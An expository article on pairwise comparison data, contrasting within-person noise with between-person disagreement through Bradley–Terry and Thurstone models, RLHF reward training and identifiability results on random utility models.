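# Within-person noise and between-person disagreement in pooled comparison data

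## Pooled comparisons and the score fitted to them

A pairwise comparison is one person's judgment about which of two items is better. People often find such judgments easier than rating each item, and since at least the 1920s researchers have used them to build scales for qualities that no instrument measures directly. Researchers usually turn comparisons into a scale with the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which gives every item a single score. Statisticians use it to rank sports teams, market researchers to estimate the appeal of products, and AI developers to train language models to produce answers that score highly.

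Annotators, the people who supply the comparisons, sometimes disagree with one another, and the same annotator sometimes gives different answers to the same comparison. A model with one score per item does not separate these two kinds of variation.

### What a comparison dataset contains

In machine learning, a comparison is usually a triplet of a context, the response the annotator preferred and the response the annotator rejected. For a language model, the context is a prompt and the responses are two answers to it. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) start from this triplet.

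Annotators often record how strongly they prefer a response as well as which one they prefer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a five-point scale that runs from a strong preference for A, through a tie, to a strong preference for B, and an eight-point scale that leaves out the tie. Developers then usually keep the direction of the preference and discard its strength, so someone who barely preferred A and someone who was certain about it tend to leave the same record. Meta used the strength when training Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements.

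*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI collected comparisons for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine responses to a prompt at a time. The reward-model data covered about 33,000 training prompts. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, all from one person at one sitting. Pairs from the same ranking were so strongly correlated that when the researchers shuffled the pairs into a single dataset, the reward model overfitted (it learned the training examples too closely to do well on new ones). They solved this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together. The model still received only prompts and responses, without any information about who had ranked them.

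That information is often hard to recover from public datasets. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) tried to compare two groups of annotators on the same items and could do so in only two of four datasets. HelpSteer2 contains aggregated scores without annotator identities. PRISM gives each conversation to a single participant, so no two people judge the same item. MultiPref, one of the two usable datasets, has 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models, each judged by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. The two experts on an item gave different labels 50.1% of the time, where a tie was one of the possible labels.

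### The Bradley–Terry model

Suppose that 100 annotators each compare response A with response B, and 70 of them choose A. The Bradley–Terry model gives each response a score, r, and connects the scores to the choices by the formula

P(A chosen over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 between the scores gives 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. To get 70% the gap must be ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. (Thurstone's older model does the same job with a normal curve in place of the logistic one.)

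The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves the predictions unchanged. A score of 3 therefore has meaning only relative to the scores of other responses, and someone has to choose where zero is. OpenAI's researchers shifted their scores so that the answers written by their contractors averaged 0. Because annotators compare responses to the same prompt, the comparisons would also allow a different constant to be added for each prompt.

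To fit the scores, one searches for the values that make the recorded choices most probable. Each comparison contributes a loss of

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected),

and fitting means making the average loss as small as possible. If the model has put A two points above B, an annotator who chooses A adds 0.13 to the total and an annotator who chooses B adds 2.13. An overconfident gap is expensive even when dissenters are few. For the 100 annotators, the average loss at a gap of d is

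−0.7 log σ(d) − 0.3 log(1 − σ(d)).

The slope of this curve is σ(d) − 0.7. It is zero when σ(d) equals 0.7, which gives the same gap of 0.85 as before. The average loss at that gap is 0.61, the minimum for any choice of scores, compared with 0.69 for a model that rates the two responses equally.

With a single pair, the Bradley–Terry model can always match the observed share. With three items, the scores that fit two of the pairs also determine the prediction for the third. If annotators choose A over B 70% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, the two score gaps add up to 1.69, and the model predicts that they choose A over C 84% of the time. Real annotators may choose A over C at a different rate. Pukdee and colleagues show that some sets of choice probabilities can't be produced by any Bradley–Terry scores, so a fit to such data can only be an approximation.

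### From scores to a trained language model

A reward model can score responses that nobody has compared. Developers take a language model, attach a small final layer that outputs a single number, and train it with the loss above. The score is then a function of the prompt and the response, whereas the classical model fits a separate score for each item.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use this function as a target. The language model answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher scores. Since the reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, developers add a penalty for straying too far from the starting point. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, give the standard objective, which in slightly abbreviated form is to maximise

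E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer, π is the model in training and π_ref is the model it must stay near. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two models' probabilities are, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from π_ref.

The ideal solution multiplies the probability that π_ref gives to each answer by exp(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. The size of a score gap therefore matters as well as its sign. If the starting model produces A and B equally often and β is 1, the gap of 0.85 leads the trained model to favour A by 7 to 3, the same as the split among the annotators. With β at 0.1, the odds become (7/3)^10, or about 4,800 to 1. Real training only approximates this solution, but a weak penalty can still turn a 30% minority's choice into an answer that the model almost never gives.

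Direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used alternative, does not use a separate reward model. It rearranges the ideal solution so that β log(π/π_ref) replaces the score, then applies the same Bradley–Terry loss to the same pooled comparisons.

RLHF has also become a smaller part of post-training, which Lambert describes as also including training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions. AI systems now supply much of the feedback that once came from people. Human comparisons are used mostly for style and other preferences that are hard to quantify, where people can disagree most.

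The usual pipeline does not use the annotator's identity. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes the typical arrangement as fitting a reward model to pooled judgments and then optimising the resulting score. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a comparison but is not an input to the reward model, including both a person's noisy decisions and the diverse preferences of a population. They prove that the fitted score ranks items by the Borda count, a voting rule.

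Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that the standard pipeline implicitly assumes aggregating pooled comparisons recovers the true signal whenever annotators disagree. They find this assumption plausible for many tasks in which one response is clearly better, but less so for judgments about political neutrality, harm or emotional support, because annotators may read the criteria differently or have no settled view.

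### Noise within a person and disagreement between people

The 70% in the example could have arisen in more than one way. The 100 annotators represent a large population, and each comparison comes from one person drawn at random from that population.

In one possible world, each person would choose A on 70% of occasions if asked repeatedly. In another, 70 people always choose A and 30 always choose B. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, call worlds of these kinds "homogeneous noisy" and "persistent split". In both, a comparison has a 70% chance of favouring A, so the Bradley–Terry gap is 0.85.

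Let p_i be the probability that person i chooses A on any one occasion. *Within-person noise* is the variation in one person's answers to the same comparison on different occasions. It is greatest when p_i is 0.5 and disappears when p_i is 0 or 1. *Between-person disagreement* is a lasting difference in p_i between people.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, illustrate the same distinction with factual claims. Two annotators judge, on two occasions, whether vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of bone fractures. One answers "true" both times and the other "false" both times. When asked whether Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, one of them answers "true" at first and "false" later. The difference over vitamin D is lasting, while the "false" answer about Venus is a lapse. Chew and colleagues call both of these errors, which is reasonable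 for factual claims. But when the question is which of two answers is more helpful, the 30 people who always choose B need not be mistaken. A second version of the framework allows the true label to differ between annotators.

A short calculation shows how the two sources add up. Count a choice of A as 1 and a choice of B as 0, and let p be the average of p_i over the population. The variance of a single pooled answer is p(1 − p), or 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Writing E for an average over people, one can subtract E[p_i²] from this expression and add it back:

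p(1 − p) = E[p_i] − (E[p_i])²

= (E[p_i] − E[p_i²]) + (E[p_i²] − (E[p_i])²)

= E[p_i(1 − p_i)] + Var(p_i).

The noise term, E[p_i(1 − p_i)], is the variance of a person's own answers, averaged over people. The disagreement term, Var(p_i), is the spread of the individual probabilities around the population average. By the law of total variance, the two terms add up to the variance of the pooled answers.

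When every p_i is 0.7, the noise term is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and the spread is zero. When 70 people have a p_i of 1 and 30 have a p_i of 0, nobody's answers vary, so the noise term is zero. The 70 are 0.3 above the average and the 30 are 0.7 below it, so the spread is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. The total variance is the same in both cases. The table also includes a case with both noise and spread.

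| World | Each person's p_i | Noise | Disagreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 0.7 for all 100 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Fixed camps | 1 for 70 people, 0 for 30 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Mixed | 0.9 for 50 people, 0.5 for 50 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

The size of these numbers depends on how the two choices are coded. Saravanan and colleagues code them as +1 and −1, so their measure of persistent disagreement is four times Var(p_i), or 0.84 for the fixed camps.

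Rates of agreement between annotators do not separate within-person noise from between-person disagreement either. Two people drawn at random make the same choice 58% of the time in all three worlds (0.7² + 0.3²). OpenAI's researchers reported that their contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which they thought was quite high. That figure alone does not show how much of the remaining 27.4% came from individuals wavering and how much from settled differences between them.

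Within-person noise and between-person disagreement call for different remedies. If everyone has the same underlying preference but answers inconsistently, more comparisons will reveal that preference. If people have fixed, opposing preferences, more comparisons measure the 70/30 split more precisely, but 30 people still prefer B. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, treats such disagreement as a property of the annotator pool that further labels do not reduce. Someone then has to decide whose preference counts and whether everyone should get the same answer.

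More data does not always reduce noise, though. In the mixed world, half the people choose A 50% of the time. They may be torn between two good responses, or, as Ghafouri and colleagues warn, they may have no preference and answer only because the task requires it, in which case asking them again will not produce a preference.

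## When judgments from many people may share one scale

In the 1920s Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, worked out how to build a scale from inconsistent answers. His theory first covered one person judging the same pair many times, and he then extended it to groups in which each person judges a pair only once. The extension needs an assumption about how people differ, and Thurstone had doubts about it from the start.

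### One person's scale

A person who compares the same two specimens of handwriting many times may not always prefer the same one. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), explained this by supposing that each specimen produces a reaction in the observer that varies from one occasion to the next. He called the reaction a *discriminal process* and left open whether it was mental, neural or chemical. In his model, the observer prefers whichever specimen produces the higher reaction at the time.

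A specimen's *scale value*, S, is the position of the reaction it produces most often. Its *discriminal dispersion*, σ, is the standard deviation of the reactions around that point. A specimen that seems excellent one day and mediocre the next has a large dispersion.

Nobody can observe these reactions directly, so Thurstone had to decide how to space them along a scale. He defined the scale as the spacing that gives one person's reactions to a specimen a normal distribution. This definition becomes testable only with several specimens, because the same spacing then has to produce a normal distribution for all of them.

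When the observer compares A with B, the difference between the two reactions also follows a normal distribution. Its mean is S_A − S_B and its variance is

σ_A² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Aσ_B,

where r is the correlation between the two reactions in the same judgment. An observer in a generous mood may see more merit than usual in both specimens, which makes r positive. If a fine specimen makes the one beside it look worse, r is negative.

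The observer chooses A whenever the difference is above zero. This gives the law of comparative judgment:

S_A − S_B = x_AB √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Aσ_B).

Here x_AB is the proportion of choices for A, converted into standard deviations of a normal curve. A proportion of 50% gives an x of 0, and 84% gives an x of 1. The law also predicts choices from scale values. If A is 1 above B and both dispersions are 1, the observer chooses A 76% of the time when r is 0. This rises to 84% when r is 0.5, because errors that move together partly cancel.

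### The five cases

If every pair had its own correlation, there would always be more unknowns than observed proportions. Thurstone therefore set out five cases, which add assumptions one at a time.

| Case | Whose judgments | Added assumption | SD of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | One person, many times | r is the same for every pair | √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Aσ_B) |
| II | Many people, once per pair | Perceived values are normal across the group | As in Case I |
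| III | As in Case II | r is 0 | √(σ_A² + σ_B²) |
| IV | As in Case II | Dispersions are similar | About 0.707(σ_A + σ_B) |
| V | As in Case II | Dispersions are equal | 1.414σ |

In Case I, one specimen sets the zero point and the unit. Five specimens then leave nine unknowns (four scale values, four dispersions and r), and the ten pairs are just enough to solve for them. Thurstone thought r = 0 was reasonable for complicated items such as handwriting, where he expected contrast effects to be slight. Case IV makes the equation linear, which mattered when people did the arithmetic by hand. Thurstone considered Case V suitable for coarse scaling and warned against assuming equal dispersions without an experimental test.

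Case V is the closest relative of the Bradley–Terry model. It gives the probability of choosing A over B as

Φ((S_A − S_B) / 1.414σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Bradley–Terry has the logistic function in place of Φ. In the earlier example with 70% on each of two pairs, Bradley–Terry predicted 84% for A over C, and Case V predicts 85%. With 90% on both pairs, the predictions are 98.8% and 99.5%.

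*The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) examined the connection through Luce's choice axiom, which takes the same form as Bradley–Terry when there are only two options. If the errors follow a double exponential distribution, a lopsided bell curve, their differences follow a logistic distribution exactly. Yellott also proved that other error distributions lead to the same predictions for pairs, so one could not identify the error distribution even from perfect data on pairs.

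The shape of the curve therefore matters less than the assumption that the same spread applies to every item and every person. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017) explain in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* that Case V uses a single normal distribution for both the variation between observers and the variation within each observer. They set the unit of their scale so that a difference of 1 means a 75% preference, whatever the size of the combined spread.

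### Many judges, one judgment each

Case I defines the scale's spacing so that one person's reactions to a specimen are normally distributed. Case II keeps that spacing and assumes that the values different people see in a specimen are also normally distributed, which is an empirical claim about people.

Thurstone thought that judgments of lifted weights from many people could probably share one scale, because several hundred people who each lift a cylinder once should produce much the same kind of distribution as one person who lifts it several hundred times. He was less certain about handwriting and English composition, but for practical purposes he accepted the same assumption, provided that judges were not "split in some curious way" by strong likes and dislikes of individual features. If half the judges love ornate capitals and half detest them, the values for an ornate specimen will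 form two clusters, with few people near the mean.

The step from Case I to Case II also changes what dispersion measures. For one observer it is within-person noise, while for a group it also includes between-person disagreement. Thurstone used the same word for both. *Equally Often Noticed Differences* describes an ambiguous specimen as one in which several hundred judges see very different degrees of excellence. Thurstone's later paper *The Measurement of Value* proposes defining a group's morale by the dispersions of its debatable issues.

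Thurstone's study of the seriousness of crimes, *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, was an early attempt to build a pooled scale of social values. He gave 266 students at the University of Chicago 19 offences in all 171 possible pairs. The students underlined the more serious offence in each pair and had to guess if the two seemed equal. Forgery seemed worse than bootlegging to 75.4% of them.

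Thurstone converted the proportions into standard deviations and, assuming equal errors, added the columns of his table to get the scale values. Vagrancy had the lowest value and served as the zero point. Rape had the highest, although 56% of the students had chosen homicide when they compared the two directly. An offence's scale value depends on its comparisons with all the others, and Thurstone thought the reversal might be due to unreliable data.

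He then estimated a separate error for each offence and used it to test the scale. Seduction had a value of 2.273 and an error of 0.438, while forgery had a value of 1.562 and an error of 0.613. The predicted x was

(2.273 − 1.562) / √(0.438² + 0.613²) = 0.94,

which means that 83% of the students should consider seduction worse. The actual figure was 82%. Some other predictions were off by 6 or 7 percentage points, and a few by 8 or 9.

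Thurstone called the move from one observer to 266 "a weak point in the argument" and defended it by citing the good fit. The fit is evidence that the total spread of judgments about these offences was roughly normal. It can't show where the spread came from, because the sum of two independent normal variables is also normal. Students who wavered could have produced the same table as students who held firm but different views.

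Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, notes that answers from different people are independent if each person makes one comparison, but that several answers from the same person probably are not. Each student here gave 171 answers, and a student with severe views on smuggling would apply those views in all 18 pairs that included it. An analysis that treats the 45,486 answers as independent will therefore overstate the precision of the estimated scale values.

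Thurstone did not always follow his own warning about split groups. In *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, he applied Case V to preferences among nationalities, although he later acknowledged that such preferences are closely related to a person's own nationality.

### How pooling shrinks a difference

One can separate the two sources of variation by writing the utility of item i to person j on occasion t as

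U_ijt = m_i + d_ij + e_ijt.

The item's value, m, is its average over people and occasions. The term d is one person's lasting deviation from that average, and e is a momentary error. *Bayesian Thurstonian IRT Modeling* uses a similar equation for psychological tests in which people rank statements. In those tests, the lasting deviation comes from the test taker's traits.

For two items, the difference that a person perceives on one occasion is

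(m_A − m_B) + (d_Aj − d_Bj) + (e_Ajt − e_Bjt).

The middle term varies between people and the last term varies between occasions. If the two are independent, their variances add. When both are normal, the share of pooled comparisons that favour A is

Φ((m_A − m_B) / √(V_within + V_between)).

Suppose A's value is 1 above B's, and the momentary errors in the difference have a standard deviation of 1. If everyone has the same tastes, people choose A with probability Φ(1), or 84%. If lasting differences between people add a variance of 3, the total variance is 4, the standard deviation is 2, and the pooled rate falls to Φ(0.5), or 69%.

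An analyst who assumes that everyone shares the same tastes, and that the standard deviation is still 1, will convert 69% into a difference of 0.5, which is half the true average difference of 1. The Bradley–Terry gap falls by about the same proportion, from 1.67 to 0.81.

If everyone had the same true difference of 0.5, the pooled rate would also be 69%, and each person would choose A at that rate. In the population with lasting differences, 28% of people choose B more often than A. Someone one standard deviation below the mean chooses A only 23% of the time, and someone one standard deviation above it almost always chooses A.

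A person who answers the same comparison twice gives the same answer about 80% of the time with lasting differences of this size between people, and 57% of the time without them. Lasting differences account for three quarters of the variance in utility here, but only a little over half of the variance in the recorded choices (about 0.11 out of 0.21).

If the between-person variance is the same for every pair, all the differences shrink by the same factor, so the order of the items and the relative sizes of the gaps don't change. The estimate is then misleading only if someone reads it as a typical person's strength of preference.

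The distortion is worse when people disagree about some pairs more than others. Suppose another pair, C and D, has the same average difference of 1 and the same momentary error but no lasting disagreement. The pooled rate is then 84%, so the fitted gap between C and D is twice the gap between A and B. In RLHF, where the size of a score gap affects training, the language model would be trained more strongly towards C than towards A.

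In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone described a similar problem with three specimens. If specimens B and C both have a value 2 above A's, and the dispersions are 1 for A and B and 3 for C, judges will choose B over A 92% of the time but C over A only 74% of the time, and split evenly between B and C. Case V can't match all three rates, because the even split requires equal scores for B and C, while the comparisons with A require a lower score for C.

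The order of items can stay the same even when the proportions change substantially. Thurstone recounts an experiment by Fred Eggan in which five groups compared the same nationalities but answered different questions. One group said which nationality they would rather associate with, and another which they would rather have their sister marry. The proportions looked quite different, but the order was essentially the same. Thurstone suspected that the wording greatly affected the dispersions but had little effect on the order.

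### Predicting first choices

About twenty years after his first work on the law, Thurstone took up the reverse problem of predicting what people will choose once a scale and its dispersions are known. In the introduction to a collection of papers also titled *The Measurement of Value*, he called this the prediction of choice and applied it to both election candidates and brands of canned goods.

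With two items and normal distributions, the item with the higher mean always wins a majority. With three, an item that divides people can win the most first choices despite a lower mean. Suppose nearly everyone gives soup and pasta a value of 0, while the values for curry have a mean of −0.3 and a standard deviation of 3. Curry loses to each of the others by 46% to 54%. But most people who like curry like it strongly, so it gets about 46% of first choices, while soup and pasta share the other 54%.

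A pooled scale built from the pairs would place curry last. A restaurant that could serve only one dish might reasonably follow that scale. A restaurant with all three on its menu would also need the dispersions to predict which dish would sell best. *An empirical study of some election systems* also considers the variance of candidates' rankings, which it interprets as their polarising effect on the electorate.

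### Giving each judge a scale

Thurstone eventually conceded that the normal distribution was "almost certainly not valid" for groups judging some kinds of items, such as artichokes, oysters and corn bread. He described a newer method that assumes only that one person's repeated judgments have normally distributed errors. Researchers can then find out whether the values across a population are normal, skewed or in two clusters.

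Later statisticians and psychologists built lasting differences between people into the model. Cattelan uses a survey in which 303 students in Vienna compared six universities where they might spend a semester. Milan and Barcelona were fairly close, with 104 students preferring Milan, 132 preferring Barcelona and 67 having no preference. But language skills had a large effect. Among students whose main subject was not management, Cattelan's estimates imply that those who knew Italian but not Spanish had a 79% chance of choosing Milan, compared with 15% for those who knew Spanish but not Italian. The pooled counts don't show this split over one feature of the universities, which is the problem Thurstone had warned about.

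Known characteristics such as language explain only part of the disagreement. In 2001 the psychometrician Ulf Böckenholt proposed giving each judge a personal score for each item, made up of the item's average score, the effect of the judge's known characteristics and a remaining personal deviation. The model is hierarchical, with one level describing a judge's answers and another describing how the deviations vary across judges. Because it estimates an average and a spread across judges, other judges' answers can help estimate the scores of a judge who has answered only a few comparisons. *Hierarchical modeling of paired comparison data* (2001) shows that standard software for multilevel data can fit a model of this kind that uses a logistic curve.

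Versions that use Thurstone's normal curve needed another change. If a judge has one fixed value for each item throughout a session, a judge who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Real judges sometimes prefer C to A instead, and *Thurstonian Covariance and Correlation Structures for Multiple Judgment Paired Comparison Data* points out that Thurstone's model gives such answers a probability of zero. In 1987 Yoshio Takane solved this by adding a separate random error for each pair. The item values then vary between judges, while the errors vary between comparisons made by the same judge.

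Takane's errors are not quite the same as within-person noise. A judge might always compare A with B on price but B with C on quality. If the judge sees each pair only once, that lasting habit and a momentary slip can produce the same data.

These models are also limited in what they can show about individual items, because comparisons contain information only about differences between items. If a judge's values all rise by the same amount, the judge's choices stay the same. Cattelan gives two versions of an example with three items. In the first, each item's value has a variance of 1 across judges, and the values are uncorrelated. In the second, the variances are 0.75, 1.5 and 1.25, and some of the correlations are positive. The difference between any two items has a variance of 2 in both versions, so no set of comparisons can distinguish them. The analyst therefore has to adopt a convention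 before saying which item people disagree about most.

Researchers can also make the opposite assumption, that everyone shares the same underlying values and some people are less accurate. *A Cognitive Model for Aggregating People's Rankings* makes this assumption for questions with a true answer and gives each person a separate error size. The approach suits factual rankings, but applied to matters of taste, it would treat a person with consistent, unusual preferences as an unreliable judge.

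A hierarchical model estimates a person's lasting deviations from their answers across several comparisons. It therefore needs a record of which answers came from the same person, which anonymous comparisons lack.

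## Why anonymous comparisons cannot separate error from disagreement

From anonymous comparisons, an analyst learns only how often people choose each item over each of the others. Very different populations can produce the same rates, including some in which nobody makes errors.

### Two readings of random utility

In a *random utility model*, a random process gives every item a utility, and the chooser takes the item with the highest one. Only the order of the utilities affects the choice, so adding up the probabilities of all the draws that produce the same order gives a probability distribution over rankings. H. D. Block and Jacob Marschak proved in 1960 that the two descriptions are equivalent, and *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* (Chang, Narita and Saito, 2023) defines the model as a distribution over rankings.

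Suppose a model gives a total probability of 0.7 to the rankings that place A above B. This could mean that one person draws a new ranking before each choice, or that everyone in a population keeps one ranking for life. The formulas are the same in both cases. Turansick (2021), in *Identification in the Random Utility Model*, describes an agent who draws a ranking for every decision. Chang and colleagues consider a population with fixed rankings, where a choice probability is, for example, a product's market share.

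Block and Marschak wrote about how an individual's responses vary. Duncan Luce and Patrick Suppes, who surveyed the field for psychologists in 1965, also dealt mainly with subjects who choose repeatedly. In the 1970s the economist Daniel McFadden applied the same mathematics to populations, such as commuters choosing how to travel. He split utility into a part that reflects representative tastes and a random part, peculiar to the individual, that stands for tastes the analyst can't observe. If a commuter takes the bus every day for reasons the analyst doesn't know, the random part covers those reasons, even though the commuter isn't making an error.

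On McFadden's reading, the Bradley–Terry model can fit perfectly even when nobody errs. Give person j a fixed utility for item i of

u_ij = s_i + g_ij,

where s is a value common to everyone and g is a draw from a Gumbel distribution, the double exponential curve in Yellott's work. Each person has an independent draw for each item and keeps it permanently.

To find the share of people who prefer A to B, turn each utility into a waiting time, e^(−u), so that the item with the highest utility has the shortest wait. With a standard Gumbel draw, the waiting time follows an exponential distribution with rate e^s, like the time until a radioactive atom decays. When two such processes race, each finishes first with a probability equal to its share of the total rate:

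P(A preferred to B) = e^(s_A) / (e^(s_A) + e^(s_B)) = σ(s_A − s_B).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula. In their survey, Luce and Suppes credited the result to Eric Holman and A. A. J. Marley. People with fixed but differing preferences could produce the 70%, 70% and 84% of the earlier three-item example, just as identical people who waver would. So a good fit to the formula is not evidence that the variation is noise.

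### Opposite people cancel out

Even an analyst who knows that nobody makes mistakes can't always work out what people prefer. Suppose there are three answers, a, b and c, and abc stands for someone who ranks a first and c last. In one population, half the people are abc and half are cba. In another, half are bac and half are cab. In both populations, every comparison between two answers splits 50/50.

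If people instead choose their favourite from all three answers, the first population splits between a and c, because b is everyone's second choice. In the second population, half the people choose b, and the other half choose c and like b least.

The two rankings in each population are opposites, so on any pair they add one vote to each side. Replacing two people with opposite rankings with any other two such people therefore leaves every pairwise rate unchanged. The same is true if people err according to the Bradley–Terry model, because σ(z) and σ(−z) add up to 1.

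With three or more items, there are also too few pairwise choice rates to determine the distribution over rankings. Three items have six possible rankings, so five shares are free to vary, but the three pairs give only three rates. Choices from the full set give two more. Block and Marschak showed that with up to three items, the choice rates from every *menu* (every set of items on offer) do determine the distribution. With four items, 23 shares are free to vary, but all the menus together give only 17 independent rates.

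### Fishburn's four items

In 1998 Peter Fishburn gave an example with four items in which even choice frequencies from every possible menu cannot distinguish two populations. In one population, half the people rank the items abcd, from best to worst, and half rank them badc. In the other, half rank them abdc and half rank them bacd.

Everyone in both populations ranks a and b above c and d. If a menu contains both a and b, half of each population chooses a and half chooses b. If it contains only one of them, everyone chooses that one. If it contains only c and d, each population again splits evenly. The two populations therefore produce the same choice shares on every menu, although no ranking appears in both.

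The two populations differ in which preferences go together. People who prefer a to b also prefer c to d in the first population, but d to c in the second. If a company uses a customer's preference for a over b to guess which of c and d the customer prefers, a rule that is always right for one population is always wrong for the other.

Turansick explains the problem by treating each ranking as a route that starts with all four items and removes them one at a time, from most to least preferred. Every route in Fishburn's example passes through the set {c, d}. Half the people reach it by removing a and then b, and half by removing b and then a. Half then remove c next, and half remove d. The choice rates determine these shares, but not how many of the people who removed a first go on to remove c next.

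Turansick proves that uniqueness can fail only through this kind of mixing. With data from every menu, a distribution over rankings is unique if and only if it never contains two rankings that

- have the same set of items at the top, and
- differ in order both within that set and among the items below it.

The rankings abcd and badc violate this condition, since both put a and b in the top two places but order the top pair and the bottom pair differently. When more than one distribution fits the data, the data don't even determine which rankings occur.

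Assuming that the data follow the Bradley–Terry model does not help separate error from disagreement. Luce's choice rule extends the model to choices among more than two items by making each item's probability of being chosen proportional to e^s, where s is the item's score. Turansick shows that when data on four or more items follow this rule, more than one distribution over rankings always fits them, because such data do not rule out any ranking.

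An extra assumption can restore uniqueness. The *single-crossing* condition takes a fixed order of the items and requires that people can be lined up so that preference between any two items switches at most once along the line, and in the same direction for every pair. Only the first of Fishburn's populations satisfies the condition if the items are ordered a, b, c, d, and only the second does if they are ordered a, b, d, c. The analyst gets a unique answer either way, but it depends on the order assumed. Assuming an order may be reasonable for political parties on a left–right scale, but it is harder to justify for answers that differ in length, tone and accuracy at once.

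### What one comparison leaves open

The annotators discussed so far have all had a definite ranking, at least when they chose. But some annotators may have no preference, and Saravanan and colleagues include such annotators in a theorem about a single forced choice between A and B.

In their model, a person may prefer A (+1), prefer B (−1) or have no strict preference (0). The zero covers ties, refusals and answers that the person can't compare. Let m be a person's probability of +1 minus their probability of −1, and let a be their probability of 0. Three quantities then describe the population:

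- μ, the mean of m, is the overall lean towards A.
- τ, the variance of m between people, is the persistent disagreement (four times the earlier Var(p_i)).
- α, the mean of a, is the *non-binary mass*, the share of responses with no strict preference behind them.

When the task forces a choice, the model has people without a preference toss a fair coin. The share of choices for A is then (1 + μ)/2, so anonymous comparisons reveal μ. The other two quantities can take any non-negative values that satisfy

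α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

Both limits hold because someone with no preference a fraction a of the time can't lean further than 1 − a in either direction. Averaging over people gives |μ| ≤ 1 − α. Since m lies between −1 and 1, m² is no larger than |m|, so the average of m² is also at most 1 − α. τ is that average minus μ², so it is at most 1 − α − μ². Saravanan and colleagues show that every combination inside these limits is possible by constructing two populations. In the first, everyone is identical and τ is 0. The second contains firm As, firm Bs and people with no preference, and τ reaches its maximum. Mixing the two gives every value of τ in between.

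With an even split, μ is 0 and the limits reduce to α + τ ≤ 1. Everyone might have a strict preference that changes at random each time (τ and α both 0). There might be two fixed camps of equal size (τ = 1), or nobody might have a preference (α = 1).

The running example of 70 choices for A out of 100 corresponds to μ = 0.4. The limits are then α ≤ 0.6 and τ ≤ 0.84 − α, which allow all of these populations:

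| Population | α | τ |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time | 0 | 0 |
| 70% always prefer A, 30% always prefer B | 0 | 0.84 |
| 60% always prefer A, 20% always prefer B, 20% have no preference | 0.2 | 0.64 |
| 40% always prefer A, 60% have no preference | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| Everyone has no preference 60% of the time and otherwise prefers A | 0.6 | 0 |

In the last two rows, nobody ever prefers B, although B receives 30% of the choices. The fourth row still has some persistent disagreement, because people who firmly prefer A differ from people who have no preference. A positive τ therefore doesn't prove that a population contains opposing camps.

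The limits tighten as choices become more one-sided. If 95% of choices favour A, α can be at most 0.1 and τ at most 0.19. Anonymous data can therefore rule out large disagreement about a lopsided comparison, but they constrain it least when the choices are close to evenly split.

Assuming a fair coin also makes the problem easier than it may be. If people with no preference tend to pick the longer answer, or the one on the left, even μ is uncertain. A population with no preferences at all would produce the 70% if its members picked A out of habit 70% of the time.

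Collecting more anonymous comparisons doesn't help, because if two populations have the same choice rates, any test based on such comparisons is wrong about at least one of them at least half the time. In simulations with 512 anonymous comparisons per pair, a rule that used only those choices did little better than chance at distinguishing populations with mostly noise, substantial persistent disagreement, or many missing preferences. Saravanan and colleagues show that repeated answers from the same annotator would recover τ, and that an option to abstain would recover α.

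### Whether a formula can help

The theorem assumes nothing about how a person's answers to different comparisons are related. An analyst who assumes that each person follows the Bradley–Terry model can learn more. If people have different scores, the pooled rates usually don't follow the model, so a poor fit suggests that people disagree.

For example, suppose half the annotators put A two points above B and B two points above C, while the other half have no preference and choose at random. The pooled rates are 69% for A over B, 69% for B over C and 74% for A over C. A single Bradley–Terry model that matches the first two rates predicts 83% for the third. The gap of 9 percentage points would be easy to detect in a large dataset.

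*On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studies a population with two types of people, each with its own Bradley–Terry scores, observed only through anonymous comparisons. It shows that with five or more items, the pairwise rates almost always determine both sets of scores and the share of each type. Five items give ten rates for nine unknowns (four free scores per type and one share), while four items give only six rates for seven unknowns.

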